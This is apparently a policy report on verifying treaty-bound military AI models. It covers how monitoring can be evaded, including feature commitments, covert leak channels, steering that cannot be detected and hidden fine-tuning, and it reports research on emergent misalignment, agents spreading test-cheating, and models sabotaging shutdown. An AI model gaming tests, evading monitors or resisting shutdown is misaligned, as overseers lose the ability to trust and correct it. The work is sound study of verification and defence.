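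An independent researcher proposed the April 2026 protocol in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, most of them zero. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one layer. The provider publishes a hash of the whole record with the answer, before it learns which tokens the verifier will ask about. The verifier then compares the revealed features with reference values.

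Liu tested the protocol on three models of 1.7 to 9 billion weights. It detected all 17 attempted substitutions, including models fine-tuned to imitate the right features, and rejected none of 112 honest samples from the smallest model. Liu also tested a version of an older method, which requests the evidence after the answer, on 11 of the substitutes. It missed all 11 because the provider could use the genuine model just for the checks. The commitment added at most 2.1% to running time when the server handled 32 requests together.

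However, the provider can still run both models, send the user the substitute's answer and commit to the genuine model's features. Liu found that this costs about as much as honest service, so a company that wants to save money has no reason to do it. North would cheat in order to send a different order, and would be willing to pay for a second model. South should therefore prefer replay to this protocol, unless something else ties the recorded features to the order that North sent.

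### Leaks, false alarms and unfinished hardware

The network tap records only what passes through its cables. North might also send signals by radio or through the power lines, and Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them entirely. Smuggling out a large model at that rate would be very slow, but North could still use a single bit to tell a captain whether to start a blockade.

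North could even send messages by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 hardware failures a day. By choosing the point in a long answer at which a fake failure occurs, North could send up to 13 bits, so 96 fake failures a day could send about a kilobit. South could hardly forbid failures, but it could look for suspicious ones in the records.

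Honest errors could cause disputes as well. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. If one honest replay in 100,000 failed and South checked 3,000 records a day, South would see about 11 false alarms a year. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if South treated every error as a violation, but that if South excused every error, North could pass off real violations as malfunctions. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how much more North must disclose after each kind of failure.

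Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure that resolves disagreements between two computers if at least one of them is honest. The computers compare their results halfway through the calculation. If the results match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this narrows a million steps to one in about 20 rounds, and both sides can then check that step independently.

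North's secrets are most at risk in the sealed facility, where South's computer handles the weights and the recorded traffic. According to Cankaya, even a few leaked bits could matter there, whereas South can tolerate small leaks from North's servers. South's computer could leak a bit by deliberately giving a wrong verdict and blocking a result, so the agreement would have to limit how many such faults it allows. The facility might need only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But either side could build a copy of the system and practise attacks on it in secret.

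Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues have a design for the tap and a software simulation that handles 39 megabits per second, but a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built a filter that works at that speed, but only for settings where one party trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and suggest starting with one AI server, one tap and one verification server.

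## How can a model's behaviour and aims change after inspection?

Even if South has confirmed that North's servers load the inspected weights, the patrol model could still begin to act differently from how it acted during inspection. North might train it further. The model might keep its weights but build up memories or read messages from other AI systems. North's operators might also rewrite its instructions, give it new tools or adjust its calculations as it runs. A hash of the inspected file reveals few of these changes.

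| What changes | Does the hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The weights themselves | Yes, if South can check the loaded file |
| Extra weights in a separate file | No, unless South hashes that file too |
| Memories and messages | No |
| System prompt and tools | No |
| Steering of the calculation | No |

South will also want to know whether the model's aims have changed, which is harder to establish than a change in behaviour. An aim is an outcome that a system pursues across many situations, trying new methods when old ones fail. If the patrol model sends a ship to block a port once, it may have misread a report. But if officers cancel the order and the model then tries to close the port in three other ways, a changed aim is a better explanation.

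*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists four processes that can produce the same suspicious behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit learned from rewards (such as "finish the task"), and pursuing a real internal goal. For example, one group of researchers reported that models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, which the researchers described as self-preservation. Later investigators traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

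### How little fine-tuning is enough

In 2023, Qi and colleagues were among the first to show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning on small amounts of data can do this, even when the data are harmless.

A very small amount of training can change a model's behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes deliberately training flawed models for study. About 20 examples, repeated ten times, made models with 7 to 20 billion weights sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. About 1,000 examples, repeated five times, made models exploit flaws in the way their work is graded. Both took far less training than the months of work on thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' framework covers.

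Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways its training examples don't teach. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code, which nobody had asked for, and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

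Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same insecure code, the researchers suspected that the model was responding to the bad intentions implied by the original insecure-code dataset.

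Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

In a follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting models looked almost normal on the standard questions. The researchers then added a harmless system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code, which made the questions resemble the insecure training examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

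| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A second experiment is closer to South's problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

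Further training on harmless data reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt. One of the original controls, training on insecure code for legitimate purposes, also caused more misalignment than it first appeared to. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

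If North fine-tunes the patrol model in June, South could therefore repeat all its March tests in July and see nothing wrong. South would be more likely to detect the change if it knew what the new training data looked like and could write similar test questions.

Models differ greatly in how easily fine-tuning affects them. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model behaves badly at a rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift is

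Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that worsens from 20% to 60% has moved half of the way to 100%, so Δ is 0.5. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models in the test.

The Qwen result should give South little reassurance. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have reached too little of the model because of its unusual architecture, and North could use another method. But the Ministral result may overstate the danger, since that model lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, and some of its bad answers may come from that loss.

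### Does emergent misalignment give a model new aims?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) presents evidence against the popular explanation that narrow training turns the model into an evil character, which would be close to a change of objective. Before any fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

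Li and colleagues also compared training data with the same content written either as advice or as computer code, and the code version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. If the model pursued an objective everywhere, its misalignment should depend less on whether a question resembles the training data.

The measurements are also rather fragile. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers using different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

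Together, these experiments are strong evidence that narrow training can change behaviour well beyond its subject, but weak evidence that it installs a new objective. South would have reason to object even if the model had no new objective, because a patrol model that gives harmful orders only in certain contexts is still dangerous.

### What deployed systems use to learn

Continual learning is a model's ability to update what it has learned while people are using it (Lawfare). There are three main ways to do it.

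The most direct is to keep training the weights, which also changes their hash.

A cheaper way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. The correction to a matrix W is the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A:

W′ = W + BA.

For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0), their product is [0.1 0; 0.2 0]. Adding it to W = [1 0; 0 1] gives [1.1 0; 0.2 1]. In this small example, B and A together have as many numbers as W. But a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 32, the size Domingues and colleagues used, needs only 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Researchers have caused emergent misalignment with a single correction of rank 1, which for a matrix of that size would be 8,192 numbers.

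Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares these corrections, called adapters, to sticky notes in a cookbook. Because an adapter can stay in its own file, North's server could load the inspected weights, whose hash would match, and then apply an adapter that changes how the model behaves. To prevent this, South would have to hash the adapters as well, or make sure that the approved software can't load any.

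The third way is external memory. The system saves notes about past work in files or a database, and its software later puts the relevant notes into the model's input. The model's weights and their hash stay the same.

Most deployed systems in 2026 combine fixed weights with external memory. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, companies update their models in separate phases, collecting feedback, fine-tuning a new version, evaluating it and then releasing it. *DriftGuard* (2026) calls persistent memory a standard component of commercial AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a memory system meant to serve hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users over several years. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on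 the free tier*, the system works in the background, combining information from many conversations without users having to ask.

Some companies do train their models on live use. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its Composer model on its users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. At that pace, South would face about 144 new hashes a month. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram describe training a separate model for each team of customers, largely through adapters.

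External memory can change an agent's behaviour without improving it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, although *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that agents with frozen weights can learn something from feedback during ordinary work.

### Safety drift with fixed weights

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether harmless memories make agents less safe over time. Counting failures alone would have been misleading. When an email assistant processed 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, failures accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

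They therefore varied only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they saved a copy of the agent's memory and tested the agent with that copy on the same 40 questions. They counted a failure only if the agent gave an unsafe answer with its memory and a safe one without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had stored.

The failure rate generally rose as memory accumulated in simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office. It reached about 30–50% for designs that search widely through old memories, but often stayed at 10–20% for a design that favours recent memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but still rose.

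A model's behaviour can change after inspection without an attacker. In one failure, an assistant read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and its memory system summarised the two amounts as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also filled agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work, then gave them 20 programming tasks on two platforms that let a model use a person's computer. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the memory grew. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on the other, so the software around a model can matter a great deal, though these counts are small.

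Memories can also distort the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, and then set tasks where these preferences should not have mattered. The notes degraded the agents' choices in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% for neutral notes. All eight models were affected, although the researchers had refined the tasks to provoke such errors. A patrol model with stored notes of an admiral's complaints about fuel costs might send too few ships to a rescue.

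Both studies provide evidence that the agents' behaviour changed, but neither change requires a new aim. The agents used the wrong information or followed an old note too readily. South could look for such changes by repeating its tests with a copy of the patrol model's current memory, because tests with an empty memory would miss them.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Other agents can also influence a model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, all based on released models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' previous programs, each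 marked as accepted or rejected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But when Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the file, a single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model.

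The starting rate in that experiment was probably high because agents read a sentence in their team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, with no example to copy, while only 4 of 68 cheated without it. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat cheated too.

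Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. With warnings from honest agents, the share stayed at 12%.

The effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it had no accepted cheat to copy and 86% of the time when it had one. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task involved programming, so the rates may not apply to patrol orders.

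Seeing an accepted cheat influenced the agents mostly through their context, and the influence largely disappeared with that context. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission or demonstrates a method, and neither explanation requires the agents to have acquired a new objective.

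A hash check would have passed throughout. If North's patrol model shares a log with other agents, South should test it with realistic entries from those agents, including bad entries that the system has accepted.

### Prompts and steering

An operator can deliberately alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, sometimes by adding a single sentence to its prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, always with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they asked the models for their names without that prompt, but in the same answer format as in training, seven of the ten said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. With the prompt, the models they analysed said it almost every time. North could prepare a patrol model in a similar way before the inspection and add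 the sentence afterwards.

Operators can also change a model's behaviour through activation steering, which adds chosen values to the model's intermediate results as it runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used this to make the Llama model trained on financial advice more honest, which cut its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can cause the same kind of broad misbehaviour as fine-tuning.

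Another kind of steering changes the probabilities just before the model picks a token. If the model gives token w the probability P(w), the operator assigns it a score s(w) and uses

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(s(w)),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that this can reproduce any other distribution Q over the tokens that P allows. The operator only has to set s(w) = log(Q(w)/P(w)), which turns P into Q.

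In the earlier example, the inspected model holds position, escorts a freighter or blocks a port with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If each order is a single token and North wants probabilities of 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07 instead, it can fine-tune the model to produce them, or keep the inspected weights and use scores of −0.057, 0 and 1.253. South would see the same pattern of orders in both cases and could not find out which method North had used, however many more questions it asked.

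Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem. The argument is theoretical and does not show that any company secretly steers its models. It also does not address how much computation the steering would take. To imitate a different model on every input, North would need the right scores for every situation, which could mean running the other model as well. A simple rule that acts only when a report mentions a certain port would take much less computation.

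Steering of this kind changes what the system does, but it isn't evidence that the model has acquired an objective. If North raises the probability of blocking a port, for example, it is pursuing its own aim.

Attribution matters less if the treaty fixes the whole system, because any unapproved change is then a breach. But South still has to show that something changed, and North could blame an odd pattern of orders on a harmless software update. Replaying an order with the approved weights and code would expose undeclared steering if the steering had changed the result. Camargo also proposes that the hardware sign one statement covering the hashes of the weights, the steering rules, the sampling settings and the server software. South would then know which steering rules were in use, but its inspectors would still have to judge whether those rules were acceptable.

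## Should an agreement freeze the weights or allow approved updates?

The simplest rule for later changes is to forbid them. South inspects the patrol model once and records one hash, and from then on North breaks the agreement if its patrol servers load any other weights. Nobody has to judge whether a change is big enough to matter. This is a real advantage, because a few dozen training examples can alter a model's behaviour and ordinary tests can miss the result. North also exposes its model to foreign inspectors only once. (The freeze has to cover adapters, prompts and the rules for stored memory too.)

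### What a frozen model costs its owner

A freeze would leave North with any flaw it found after the inspection. Suppose its engineers later learn that the model mistakes a certain kind of fishing boat for a warship. A little retraining might fix this, but the freeze forbids it. South's inspectors may have noticed the same weakness when they studied the model, and they would know that North could not retrain the model to remove it.

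The model's knowledge would also go out of date. North could describe a new port or ferry route in the model's input, though this works better for single facts than for skills.

Meanwhile, other models would improve. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, a model frozen for 18 months will fall about 21 points behind. The gap was similar between OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored almost 20 points more (162.5) in June 2026. A patrol model may not need to match the best general-purpose system, so falling behind could matter less for it.

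Still, the gap gives North a growing reason to cheat. By the deterrence formula given earlier, if North's gain from secretly using a newer model equals the penalty for getting caught, South needs more than a 50% chance of detecting it. If the gain is three times the penalty, South needs more than a 75% chance. Checks that deter North in the first year may therefore not deter it in the third.

### From proposal to rollback

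The alternative is an update channel, an agreed procedure that every change must go through before deployment. For the patrol model, it could have seven steps.

1. North proposes a change. It states the purpose, such as recognising a new class of ferry, and the tests that the new version has to pass.
2. North commits to everything that determines the result: the current weights, the training data in order, the code, the settings and the random numbers. South examines the data and code, if necessary inside a sealed facility.
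3. North trains the model on declared chips, saves the weights at regular intervals and sends South a hash of each saved copy. This prevents North from rewriting the record afterwards.
4. North proves that the committed procedure turns the old weights into the new ones.
5. South inspects the new version. It repeats the old tests and adds questions that resemble the new training data.
6. Both sides sign the hash of the new weights, and North's servers accept only weights with both signatures.
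7. Both sides keep the previous version for an agreed period. If the new one misbehaves, North restores the old weights, along with the prompts and memory that went with them.

Once that period ends, the old version should lose its approval. Otherwise, after ten updates, North would have eleven approved versions and could pick whichever suited it in a crisis.

Step 4 matters even if South inspects the new version, because a skilled trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for classifiers. If South knows that North ran only ordinary training on data that South has examined, North can't have edited the weights directly and would have had to hide any trigger in the data, which is harder but not impossible.

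### Checking that the new weights came from the old ones

Training repeats a small calculation many times. Suppose a model has one weight, 2, which it multiplies by the input to make a prediction. Given the input 3, it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9. A standard rule multiplies the error (3) by the input (3) and by a learning rate (0.01), then adds the result, 0.09, to the weight, which becomes 2.09. Anyone who has the old weight, the example and the learning rate can repeat this step and would notice if North reported 2.15 instead.

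Shavit's 2023 proposal applies the same idea to whole models. The developer keeps a training transcript of the settings, the data in order and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier picks some pairs of consecutive copies, retrains from the first copy in each pair and checks that the result is close to the second. Jia and colleagues devised this check in 2021 to help developers prove that they owned a model, and other researchers later found ways to fool it.

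A state would be a harder opponent than someone who falsely claims to own a model. It has the true transcript to work from, and might spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. It helps if North commits to the data and settings in advance, because it can't design a false transcript that leads to final weights it doesn't yet know. Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem, but suggested that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

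*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a working system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. After training, the customer chooses blocks to check, and a TEE recomputes them and compares the results. The training runs on ordinary AI chips, and the TEE never has to hold the whole model.

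In tests with 2,048 training examples, this record-keeping lengthened the training of a model with 14 billion weights by 11–28%, depending on the size of the blocks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 18–36%. The records took up between 131 and 304 gigabytes. Jin and colleagues also calculated the chance of detecting various kinds of cheating in the Llama run:

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
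|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Corrupts 10% of the training examples | 20%, chosen anywhere | 35.9% |
| Corrupts 10% of the training examples | 10%, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The last row is the most worrying for South. If North tampers with only one block, South's chance of finding it equals the share of blocks it checks, so South should check them all. The Llama run has about 128 blocks of the size used in the table, and a TEE needed 48 seconds for each. A complete check would take about 1 hour and 43 minutes, although the training took only 76 seconds. Checking a run with 100,000 examples would take about 84 hours, or a working day with ten TEEs. Two governments could easily do that for an occasional update.

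AFTUNE's assumptions fit a treaty less well. In AFTUNE, the customer supplies the training data and so knows what they contain. Under a treaty, North would supply its own data, so even a perfect check would show only that North had trained on the data it had committed to. AFTUNE also relies on TEEs, which North could attack in its own buildings. The two sides could instead recompute the blocks in the sealed facility described earlier for replay.

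### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let South check step 4 without any of its computers handling North's weights. Such proofs take far more computation than proofs about a model's outputs, because they also have to cover the calculations that adjust the weights. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights.

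An update is easier to prove if it trains only an adapter. A system called VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove each training step for a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). At that rate, one chip could prove an update of 1,000 steps in about three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar proof that also ties the new model to a committed dataset.

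Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to extend such proofs to the full training of frontier models. The developer would commit to intermediate results during training, devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, and the verifier would demand proofs for randomly chosen parts of the training. The proofs would check the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually perform, unlike those of existing systems.

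They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the training budget of a model with 405 billion weights, and that a first deployable version would take about three years. Nobody has yet proved the weight-adjusting half of training in the chips' own arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning (training by reward) or models that use only part of their weights for each token.

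*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that helps with the renewed inspection in step 5. North would first commit to the new weights. South would then choose test texts, and North would prove how well the model scored on them. North could not train the model to pass those particular tests, because it would not have seen them before committing to the weights. The proof doesn't show how North trained the model, so it would supplement step 4 without replacing it.

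| System | What it proves | Size of model | Cost | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | Checked blocks of training match the record | 14 billion weights | 11–28% longer training | Measured |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million weights | 882 seconds | Measured |
| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter training | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Measured |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on a 512-token text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Added up from tests of separate parts |
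| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled parts of full training | 405 billion weights | 2–10% of the training budget | Projected |

For the patrol model, South could therefore rely on recomputation now and use zero-knowledge proofs for small adapters and test scores. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test texts would take a single chip about 36 hours.

### Many small changes

South could approve every update and still end up with a model it would never have accepted. Suppose the agreement allows each version to differ from the previous one by a total variation distance of at most 0.01. The inspected model blocks a port with probability 0.02 in a certain situation, and each update raises this by 0.01. After ten updates, the probability is 0.12, six times the original, although no update exceeded the limit.

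South should therefore compare each new version with both the previous one and the one it originally inspected. If the agreement caps the total distance at 0.03, North can make this change only three times. The cap will eventually block useful changes too. North could then request a full inspection, and the version that passed would become the new baseline.

An agreement could also cap the total amount of training. Shavit warned that a developer might report one long training run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, every proof would include a running total of the computation used, and North could not produce a valid proof once the total passed the limit. This would stop North from building a much stronger model through many small updates. However, the cap would do little to control the model's behaviour, because changing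 it can take so little training.

### Vetoes and emergencies

If updates need South's signature, South can slow North down by withholding it. South could do this without openly refusing, by always asking for one more test. At the rate of progress Epoch AI measured, a three-month delay would amount to about 3.5 index points.

A deadline would help, but the two sides would have to decide what happens when it passes. South keeps its veto if silence counts as refusal, but if silence counts as consent, North could send so many proposals that the inspectors fail to answer one in time. A workable rule might allow North two proposed updates a year and give South 60 days to approve each update or name an agreed test that the update failed, with a third party to settle disputes. South would have another reason to respond promptly if it ran its own inspected model under the same rules.

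Urgent fixes are harder to accommodate. To propose a fix, North has to reveal the flaw to South, and the patrol model stays vulnerable until both sides sign. The agreement could let North install the fix first and submit it for inspection within 72 hours. But North could then run anything it liked for three days, which is long enough to start a blockade.

It would be safer to agree in advance on emergency measures that need no new weights. North might go back to the previous version, or switch the model off and let officers command the ships. But North could declare an emergency whenever it wanted its officers in charge, so South might insist that the ships stay behind an agreed line until the model is running again.

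Some systems, such as Cursor's programming model, are retrained too often for any of these approaches to work. North would need a new inspection every few hours, and it can't commit in advance to data that don't exist yet. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to such training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could commit to the random numbers a model uses when it generates its own training material, so that a verifier could reproduce the material later. That would help with reinforcement learning, but not with training on reports that arrive from ships.

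North would have to train the model in batches instead. It could store six months of patrol records, let South examine them, and then train on them once. The model would adapt more slowly, which may be a serious drawback in a job where conditions change weekly.

### What medical regulators already do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Manufacturers want to improve medical devices that contain AI after approval, but a full review of every change would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an optional alternative, in which the FDA reviews a plan for future changes together with the device.

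The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. The third assesses the risks of each change separately and of all of them together. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), if a change is on the list and the manufacturer follows the agreed method exactly, it only has to document the change. Any other change goes through the FDA's usual rules.

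In an example from the FDA, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows updates that speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model to be 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and the update needs no new review. When the manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again because the plan doesn't mention this change.

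Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and its developers checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. But only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

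Several of these rules would suit a treaty. The manufacturer has to compare each change with the unmodified device, which guards against gradual drift. It generally can't alter the plan without a new review, and every change has to stay within the device's intended use. If the manufacturer and the FDA can't agree on a plan, the FDA may approve the device without one. Similarly, two states that can't agree on a plan for updates could fall back on freezing the weights.

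However, the FDA has legal power over manufacturers and can largely rely on their own records of planned changes, while South has no such power over North and can't take its word. The FDA also doesn't gain from delaying a good device or learning about its flaws, as South might with North's model. Accuracy on a sample of patients is a reasonable test when nobody has trained the device to fail on one particular patient, but North might train its model to fail on one particular report from the strait.

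### Caps, ranges and expiry dates

The FDA's approach amounts to a pre-approved range of changes, which the two sides agree on before anyone wants to make one. This is the best protection against a veto, because South can't object to a change it has already accepted. Between rivals, though, the range should cover only changes that South can check completely, such as a listed compressed version or a new map in an agreed format. New weights should not qualify just by passing a set of tests.

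A cap on cumulative change works well against drift, but it depends on tests that can miss a rare trigger. An expiry date doesn't depend on measuring the change. After a year, say, the approval lapses and North has to submit the model for a full inspection. South could abuse this by failing to send inspectors, so the current version should stay lawful if the delay is South's fault.

Expiry dates also address a limit of the update channel. Fine-tuning can correct a flaw or teach the model about a new ferry, but it probably won't make an old model as good as a new one with a different design and far more training. To get a model that good, North needs to replace the old one, and South needs to inspect the replacement from the beginning.

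Two rivals would therefore probably do best to freeze the weights by default, allow one or two checked updates a year under a cap on total change from the original, and plan a replacement for when the approval expires. With a one-year term and three months to inspect the new model, North's system would be at most about 15 months old, which is 17 or 18 points behind on Epoch AI's trend. A shorter term would narrow the gap, but North would have to reveal its newest models to South more often.

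## Could another model run unseen in a declared data centre?

An update channel controls only the models that go through it, so North could run a second model on the same chips without ever submitting it for approval.

Suppose North declares a data centre with 1,000 AI chips, and South replays every patrol order it issues and finds that they all match the approved weights. If the patrol work occupies the chips for only six hours a day, another model could use the other eighteen to plan cyberattacks on South's port authority, and the record of patrol orders would look the same. Long idle periods are likely, because a patrol system needs enough chips to respond quickly whenever a report arrives.

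### Balancing the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the computing that a data centre could have done with the amount that its declared work explains. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − chip-hours explained by declared work.

In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. South can check this part with electricity meters, as long as inspectors also look for hidden cables and generators. The explained part is harder. South can work out how many operations the declared work needed, but not how fast the chips performed them. Baker and colleagues use the formula

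chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its theoretical top speed that a chip actually achieves. They put it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

Say each chip could in theory do 1,000 units of work an hour, and North's declared work adds up to 280 million units.

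| Utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 700,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 160,000 |

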